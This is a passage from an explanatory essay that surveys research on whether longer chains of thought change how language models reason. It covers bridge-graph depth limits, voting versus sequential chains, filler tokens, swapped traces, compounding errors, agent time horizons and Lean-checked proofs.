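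*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over the text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token, which would explain falling accuracy without a sudden failure of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, varied how many moves they asked for, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each one. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short sequences and then fell along a smooth curve. Because the prompt contained the rule, the experiment tested whether the models could carry out a method, and it provides less evidence about puzzles where the model must search for one.

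The point of collapse also depends on settings that have little to do with reasoning ability, such as the randomness with which language models usually pick tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off, DeepSeek R1's performance on a block-stacking puzzle collapsed at 4 blocks, compared with 30 when it was on. In the Tower of Hanoi, the same change moved the collapse by only one disk. If long chains crossed into a different kind of reasoning, one would expect the threshold to come at a similar length across tasks and to stay fixed for a given model and puzzle, but it varies in both cases.

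### When a shorter chain is better

A longer chain can also lower accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues examined the solutions Claude tried while reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, so later solutions were less accurate. With five to seven disks, later solutions were slightly more accurate. With eight or more, almost no solutions were correct, early or late.

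In experiments reported in *When More Is Less* (2025), Yuyang Wu and colleagues found that accuracy typically rose with the number of written steps up to a point, then fell. The best number of steps was higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models.

A simple calculation shows why the peak might move this way. Suppose a problem consists of 12 operations, and a strong model gets 99% of steps right when each contains one operation and 98% when each contains three. It would solve the problem 89% of the time with 12 small steps and 92% with four larger ones. A weaker model might get 97% of one-operation steps right but only 80% of three-operation steps. It would solve the problem 69% of the time with 12 steps and 41% with four, so it should write the longer chain. Harder problems contain more operations, so both models need more steps for them.

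This means that testing one model doesn't show the best chain length for another. It also helps to explain why better models often write less. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using fewer tokens. Long reasoning can also have more troubling effects, such as growing attention to irrelevant details, but these are separate from writing more steps than a task needs.

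### Exchanging thinking time for model size

If thinking time could be traded for model size at a steady rate, that would suggest that long chains differ from short ones only in degree. The classic example is from 2021, when Andy Jones trained many neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones varied the amount of computation used to train each network and the number of future positions it examined before a move. Examining about 16 times as many positions made up for a tenfold cut in training computation.

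This exchange rate was very steady, so a player with a hundredth of the training would need roughly 250 times as much search to play equally well. But Jones counted the total number of positions examined, not the length of a sequence. More training could also replace search only up to a point, since a player has to examine at least one position.

In language models, how quickly accuracy rises with longer chains depends on the question. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model with extra test-time compute could outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and it was better to use the compute for more training. Their methods combined sequential revisions with many parallel attempts, so not all of the gain came from longer chains.

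There is no comparably clean exchange rate for the leading models of 2026, because developers seldom publish a model's size or training computation, and newer models also benefit from better training methods. But the exchange is still easy to see in the tests described earlier, where GPT-5.2 needed written steps for most of the nested arithmetic and GPT-5.5 could do nearly all of it without any.

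Longer thinking can't substitute for size when a model lacks knowledge that it can't work out by reasoning. If it never learned where an obscure composer was born, another 10,000 tokens won't help unless the answer follows from things it does know. Longer thinking also helps little when a model's steps are unreliable, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. In the variable-tracking task of Chapra and colleagues, Llama 3.3 solved 40% of problems with five steps, 3% of those with ten and none with more.

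When a problem has no shallow method, a larger model can replace the chain only on small instances, by memorising cases or using its extra layers. It would need written steps again as the instances grew. To match the depth of a 10,000-token chain in one pass, an 80-layer model would need about 800,000 layers. Multiplication doesn't require such depth because most of the work can happen in parallel, but if NC and P differ, some problems do. Jones tested boards no larger than 9 × 9, so the steady exchange rate he found doesn't rule out such a limit on larger boards.

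## Is it the sequence that helps, or only the extra computation?

A longer chain of thought adds both sequential steps and total computation, and either could explain why it gives better answers. Researchers have tried to separate the two by dividing the same number of tokens among several shorter chains, or by filling the space before the answer with text unrelated to the problem.

### Twenty turns in a maze

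Suppose getting out of a maze takes 20 correct turns, each left or right, and nothing at a junction shows which way to go. Someone who turns at random gets out about once in a million attempts, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. But if she can look down one passage at each junction and see whether it is blocked, she needs only 20 looks, because a blocked passage means the other one is right.

If a million people go in and all turn at random, there is about a 61% chance that at least one gets out, and they make 20 million turns in total. The crowd does so badly because nobody can reach the second junction without passing the first.

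### The bridge-graph task

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task like this maze for language models. The model reads a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It is then given a starting point and two destinations, one in each network, and must name the destination that can be reached from the starting point. Guessing is right half the time.

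A bridge graph is a row of junctions. A short route and a long route lead from each junction to the next, and some versions add a dead end. The numbering is random, so a solver can't tell the routes apart without following them.

Mirtaheri and colleagues first compare one long chain with majority voting, in which a model writes many chains independently and the most common answer wins. A transformer can solve every connectivity problem of this type with one chain of polynomial length, by searching outwards from the starting point. Voting over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing on some graphs. This is because a constant-depth circuit can reproduce all the short chains in parallel and count the votes with a majority gate, so the procedure stays within TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 circuits can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected,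 which is a common but unproved conjecture.

To study chains of other lengths, they use a simplified solver that starts at the given point and, at each step, looks up the neighbours of one point it has already found. Suppose there are d junctions, the short routes have length l, the long ones 2l, and there are no dead ends. For any δ between 0 and 1:

- some solver that makes (1 + δ) × 2ld look-ups is right with probability at least 1 − e^(−dδ²/2);
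- no solver that makes at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld look-ups is right with probability above ½ + e^(−3dδ²/4).

With 1,000 junctions, short routes of length 10 and δ = 0.2, a chain of 24,000 look-ups fails less than once in a hundred million attempts. A chain of 12,000 beats a coin toss by at most one part in ten trillion, although the shortest path is only 10,000 long. An unguided solver takes the long route about half the time, so a chain that is too short succeeds only if it happens to take the short route at unusually many junctions. The number of short chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with d.

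This exponential gap depends on how many connections a model can follow in one forward pass. If a transformer could follow several, it might identify the short route before choosing and would not have to guess. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think that transformers are limited in how many they can follow, but acknowledge that their simplified solver has no direct theoretical backing.

### Results on bridge graphs

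Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on graphs with short routes of three connections, long routes of five and dead ends of three. Some models learned from only the shortest path; some from the path a search had found, without its dead ends; and some from every point the search had visited. All received the same number of training tokens. On graphs of depth five, the models trained on whole searches always wrote a valid path from the start to a destination. Those trained on the found path did so 11.16% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never did.

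The failures match what random choices would produce. The start has three exits, and each later junction has four, including the unused route back. In their slides, Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore put the chance of guessing the shortest path at 1/3 × (1/4)^(d−1), which is one in 768 at depth five. A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 2,300 attempts at that depth and about 2.4 million at depth ten. By contrast, the length of a full search grows only in proportion to the number of junctions.

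The short-chain models could learn to write longer chains. When the researchers retrained a model on its own successful chains at depth three, the share of valid chains rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. The chains grew longer and included backtracking, which the original training data did not contain.

Three large reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern on a smaller bridge graph. Their chains were cut off at various lengths, and the models then had to answer. They needed about a thousand tokens to do clearly better than guessing. With shorter chains, voting over as many as 64 of them helped little. However, the models spent many of those thousand tokens describing their plan, so the threshold doesn't measure how much depth the graph requires. The test also used only 32 versions of one graph.

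For the small model trained on searches, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at every total token budget. But lengthening a chain had diminishing returns, and Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mix of long chains and parallel attempts to depend on the problem.

### When many chains do as well as one

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of a model's chains are right and the rest scatter over many answers, a vote over many chains will almost always succeed. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, adding chains only makes the wrong result more certain.

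On mathematics questions, voting often compares well with a single long chain. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), parallel chains with a total budget of 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers prolonged by telling the model to keep thinking. The prolonged chain is a weak baseline, since the model had already finished. *ParaThinker* (2025) trains models to reason along several paths at once and combine them. On the 2024 AIME, its smallest model gained nothing from extending a single path beyond 32,000 tokens but continued to improve with parallel paths.

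Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 chains per question from four reasoning models. These are the averages over three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain | Tokens in the shortest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 7,083 |
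| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 5,791 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 10,109 |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 12,750 |

They also ran several chains in parallel, stopped them all when the first three finished, and took a vote among those three. This consistently beat ordinary majority voting and took up to a third less time. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) likewise finds that picking the shortest of several solutions works at least as well as voting. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), the shortest answer beat the longest for most models, though voting was usually best.

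These results are weaker evidence against long sequences than they seem. In a failed chain, the error may have caused the length rather than the reverse. The "short" chains also contained thousands of tokens, so the results show that 7,000 tokens can be better than 19,000, but not that many chains of 100 tokens could replace one of 7,000. Hassid and colleagues also find that harder questions need longer chains.

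Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion about voting. They compared independent chains with chains that build on previous attempts, using the same number of tokens, across five open models and three benchmarks. The sequential method did better in 95.6% of configurations. The results may differ because reviewing a finished attempt helps more than being made to continue after the word "Wait". The outcome of such a comparison therefore depends heavily on how researchers lengthen the chain.

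### What a reliable checker adds

With a reliable checker, one correct attempt is enough, even if all the others agree on a different answer. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At that rate, parallel attempts are nearly as good as a longer chain, and faster. But if each attempt succeeds once in a million times, a 95% chance takes about three million attempts. On bridge graphs, parallel sampling worked better with a checker that confirmed whether a chain really reached a destination than with voting, but the number of attempts needed still grew exponentially with depth.

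Checking partial results helps much more. In the maze, suppose a checker can confirm progress after every five turns. Each stage has only 32 possible routes, so trying every route in all four stages takes 128 attempts instead of about a million. The attempts within a stage can run in parallel, but each stage has to wait for the result of the one before.

The large teams of agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a checker of this type, Lean. It could reject a faulty proof of any one lemma, so an agent could try again without the rest of the team starting over. Most tasks have no such checker. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that using language models to check answers is problematic, and that some systems use external checkers with formal guarantees instead. If the checker explains what was wrong and the model uses the explanation in its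 next attempt, the attempts are sequential again.

### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Filler tokens add computation without any written intermediate results. Like the blank tokens in theoretical work on padding, they let a transformer do more computation in parallel but don't add depth.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that extra computation alone can be enough for some tasks. Small transformers had to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero, where each item was a short row of digits and only the last digit of each sum counted. The models reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer, but failed without the dots, even after five times as much training. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check for a third item that cancels it. The model can handle all the pairs at once, which for twelve items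 means 66 pairs.

The models learned to use the dots only from training examples that broke the problem into separate pairs, not from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions.

Some newer models do benefit without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested open models on tasks such as small systems of equations, and Baherwani and colleagues inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answers to their arithmetic problems. The first three rows below come from Brauer and colleagues, and the rest from Baherwani and colleagues:

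| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled facts | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested operations | 46% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested operations | 35% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33% | 31% |

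With filler, Claude Opus 4.6's score on nested operations rose from 62% to 92%. But Baherwani and colleagues couldn't insert the filler themselves for that model, and they warn that this may have distorted the result. They describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning.

Filler helps with equations even though each value depends on the one before. These problems involve only about four operations in a row, which fit within the layers of one forward pass. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values inside DeepSeek V3. With filler, the values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, whereas with written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The filler therefore seems to spread a single pass over more positions, although this comparison covers only one task.

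The model's internal data for the dots also affected its answer. When the researchers transplanted this data from one question into another, the first question's answer became much more likely. But very long rows of dots reduced the gains.

Filler can also help for reasons other than extra calculation. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when they blocked the filler positions' access to the question. Those positions can't have contributed to the calculation, so the filler must have changed something else, such as how the model distributes its attention. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points for small open models on multiple-choice questions, and smaller gains for more capable models.

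Repeating the question helps more consistently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models each prompt twice and told them not to reason. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

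Padding the prompt with dots to the same total length did not help, so the extra positions alone can't explain the benefit of repeating it. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so in the first copy the model processes the names before the question that specifies which one to find. In the second copy, it can use the question while processing the names. Repetition made little difference when models reasoned step by step, perhaps because they often restate the question anyway.

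### Chains with the wrong content

Another way to test whether the written steps matter is to make them wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained some models only on solutions, and others on solutions preceded by a record of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to solve the maze. For a third group, the record came from an unrelated maze.

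On new mazes of the same type, models trained only on solutions found a valid path 10% of the time, compared with 80% for those trained on correct records and 83% for those trained on swapped ones. In a second experiment, with randomly placed walls, models trained on swapped records succeeded 89% of the time and those trained on correct records 56%. Reinforcement learning on correct solutions then raised accuracy for both kinds of model. For the models trained on correct records in the second experiment, it also reduced the share of correct answers that came after a valid record from 81% to 43%.

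The swapped records described a different maze, so they can't have helped by describing the search. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, since accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the records and recovered when they swapped most of them. The irrelevant text may also act like filler. And the model writes the maze solution as a long list of moves, seeing the previous moves before it writes each one, so it still takes many sequential steps even when the record is useless.

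Kambhampati and colleagues argue more broadly, from this and other work, that calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it and gives users false confidence. Writing "aha", for example, doesn't show that a model has had a sudden insight. They object to reading the tokens as a logical derivation of the answer, but they accept that the tokens improve performance and don't object to research on how they do so.

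Their position is therefore compatible with the theory of serial depth. A model could store a result in its text in a form that later steps can use but a human reader can't follow. The maze experiments more strongly challenge the assumption that a long chain must be a long calculation.

Other experiments suggest that the content often matters. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the test with artificial school word problems. On problems with more steps, models trained on correct working did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled working. The result probably differs from the mazes because the answer to a word problem is a single number, so a model can't work out the intermediate values while writing the answer. But the study supports part of Kambhampati's case. Among correct answers, the share with invalid working rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations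 to 31.6% on those with 23.

The order of the steps matters too. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), deleting or shuffling whole steps in the training examples hurt accuracy far more than changing details within steps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) concludes that the content of a chain matters rather than its length. It questions earlier evidence that longer wording improves answers, because rewriting a chain to make it longer can also add useful facts or operations.

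Even in a useful chain, some of the text may do nothing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that replacing certain steps with text from another problem caused no measurable loss of accuracy, while replacing other steps the same way reduced it.

### Which tasks need the sequence?

The sequence itself helps most when a model must finish one step to find out what the next one is, as in bridge graphs or tracking a state that changes over many updates. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests state tracking with Gemma 3 12B. At each turn, the model either wrote a chain of thought or gave many immediate answers and took a vote, using about the same number of tokens either way. Voting helped slightly, but far less than the chain. A larger model without a chain also beat the vote.

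Small steps can justify the extra computation in tasks such as finding shortest paths. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), models learned to find shortest paths in graphs by training on one of two sets of written searches. The searches in one set were about 75% longer because they were less efficient, but only the model trained on that set reliably solved new graphs.

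The sequence matters much less when a task consists of separate comparisons, such as checking every pair in a list, or when the model only needs to read the question again. Competition mathematics falls in between. A chain has to be long enough to complete a solution, which may take thousands of tokens, but after that, making another attempt often helps more than extending the chain.

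## Do errors build up until long chains fail?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and LeCun argued that every token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If the model can't recover, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. On this view, the main difference between long and short chains of thought is that long ones are more likely to fail.

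### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single error ruins the result. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps possible with a 50% chance of success | Steps possible with a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 | 10 |
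| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of success. By the same formula, raising the rate to 99.99% allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance. That gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step would hardly show up on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

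The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. It also fits tokens poorly, because many could be replaced by another word without ruining the answer. The largest model that Hassid and colleagues tested was right 83% of the time in its shortest chains, which averaged 12,750 tokens. Under LeCun's assumptions, that accuracy implies about one fatal error per 70,000 tokens. Reasoning models visibly take wrong turns much more often than that, so they must recover from many of them.

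### Catching errors within the chain

If a model makes one error per 1,000 steps but corrects 90% of its errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Correcting 99% of errors would allow chains ten times longer still with the same chance of success. But as long as the share of errors corrected stays fixed, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. With 90% corrected, it falls to 37% at 10,000 steps.

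The model can offset the extra errors in longer chains by checking its work more than once. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a chain of a million steps would contain about 1,000 errors. If each review removes 90% of the remaining errors, four reviews leave an average of 0.1, and the chain has about a 90% chance of having no errors. A chain ten times as long needs only one more review for the same chance.

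This works only if a later review can catch what an earlier one missed. If the model can't detect 1% of the errors however often it checks, about ten will survive any number of reviews. If each review also mistakes one correct step in 10,000 for an error and spoils it, that adds about 100 new errors, so the total never falls below about 100.

Language models have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with runs by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where errors are harder to notice.

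### Keeping a running total

When a model fails at a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates execution with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total.

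With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake, so its error rate must have risen.

The researchers considered two explanations, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the total it started from was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history increased.

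The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. For such models, LeCun's formula underestimates how many errors build up, because one error makes the next more likely.

Reasoning removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because of reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of imitation. But the software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped, since models without reasoning also improved when the researchers removed earlier turns from their history. Telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

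Another experiment gave the model all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. These are the results for four models that reasoned first, with the success rate per word that the formula pⁿ would imply:

| Model | Words | Implied success per word |
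|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied success rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The models could correct themselves while reasoning, so these rates include the effect of any corrections. The results measure reliability over many operations but provide little evidence about depth, because additions can be done in parallel instead of one after another.

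*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of different lengths, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant rate of loss per step fit the decline better than a straight line or a threshold did. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped. The usual pattern is close to LeCun's formula, though a slowly changing rate could look much the same.

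### A million moves without a mistake

MAKER, the voting system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that errors must ruin a long chain. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that it needed only GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so a record of old mistakes can't make new ones more likely.

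For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong ones agree with each other, the correct move wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

The model's error rate was around one in 1,000. Voting reduces this to about one in a billion, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. With an error rate of one in 100, a three-vote lead would give a 34% chance, but a four-vote lead would give 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, like the number of reviews in the earlier example. If the model instead wrote many moves before each vote, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

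Voting fails when the same mistake keeps recurring, so MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

MAKER's computation is sequential, since each call must wait for the vote on the previous move. But the model did only part of the work. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, while ordinary software passed the positions along and counted the votes. Each step also has one correct answer, and a short description of the disks contains everything needed for the next step.

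Open-ended work often meets none of these conditions. Someone investigating why a company is losing customers doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good analysts may reasonably choose different next steps. The paper distinguishes executing a plan from the insight needed to make one, and leaves insight mostly to future work. In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed ways to split up a problem and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

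### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Nobody can count the steps in realistic work, so researchers again use time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them for agents working on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon for 50% success as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

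The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

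These tasks are long roughly in the sense that their steps must be done in sequence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count solving 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of the compounding-error argument described METR's early data well. In this version, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more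 subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

Several measurements don't fit a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third as long as the horizon for 50%, but METR's original study found it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. A constant failure rate would have reduced 46% to about 21% when the task length doubled.

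In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where t is the task's length in human time and s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a horizon of two hours and a k of 0.6, an agent would succeed at 20% of eight-hour tasks instead of 6%. But its horizon for 99% success would be only about six seconds, instead of a little under two minutes.

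A falling failure rate doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, because it can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, have a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. About 27% of all attempts fail in the first hour. After 16 hours, almost all the remaining attempts are at the easier tasks, and they fail at about 4% an hour. The overall failure rate has fallen, although the rate for each kind of task stayed constant.

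*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a comparable four-hour task, since both require four hours' worth of work at the same risk. If the risk falls with time, the four-hour task should be easier, because its second half is safer. For five leading models on METR's original collection of tasks, succeeding once at the longer task was harder than succeeding twice at the shorter one, which suggests that the risk rises. On METR's newer collection, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

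Zhao's test assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that goes on longer, and METR's data can't confirm this. The apparent rise could also mean that the time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026) gives a reason to suspect this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reports that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily for longer tasks.

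Repeated runs also suggest that many failures aren't random slips. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of roughly two hours, METR found that the agent always solved about a third and never solved another third. When an agent fails a task every time, it probably lacks some ability the task needs. So longer tasks may be harder partly because more of them require something the agent can't do, not only because they give it more chances to slip.

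### Seventeen million lines of proof

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. If no errors were corrected, a model would have to make fewer than one per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake. GPT-5's implied error rate in the running-total test was about one in 10,000 words.

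As with Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean makes such long proofs possible by checking each part separately. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. If it could check only the completed proof and had to start again after each failure, it would need about 22,000 attempts on average. If it could check every 100 steps and redo only the faulty block, it would do only about 10% more work than if it made no mistakes.

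But Lean doesn't decide which lemmas to try or find the idea behind a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra found the arguments for ten results, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total. People and the model then wrote the arguments up as papers, and the model translated them into Lean afterwards. The model had therefore produced long, correct arguments before Lean checked the final versions. OpenAI doesn't say how many other attempts failed, so we can't work out an error rate from the ten successes.

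Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. Evidently, models still make mistakes in long proofs, and some go undetected by both the models and their users. When Lean checks a proof, the proof's reliability depends on the checker rather than on the model or its users. Past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, though Aaronson saw no sign that the Riemann proof had exploited one.

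The number of lines is also a poor measure of how many steps depended on one another. Agents can prove separate lemmas in parallel, and much of the text may be unnecessary. Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. The original proof is therefore better evidence of reliability over a huge amount of work than of reliability over 17 million dependent steps.

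By contrast, METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent designing such a test has no checker like Lean that it can use, halfway through, to find out that it started from a bad idea.

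## Do models behave differently when they reason for longer?

In a long chain of thought, a model may plan an approach, check a result, find a mistake and go back to try something else. If these behaviours never appear in shorter chains that have room for them, long chains differ in kind, even when their answers are no better.

Models that write long chains of reasoning have usually also had special training, so either the training or the length could explain their behaviour. The cleanest experiments take one trained model and change only how long it reasons. Many of the best-known results instead compare a model before and after training, so both the training and the length differ.

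### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment"

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by using reinforcement learning to train a base model, which had learned only to continue text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format, without showing it examples of good reasoning.

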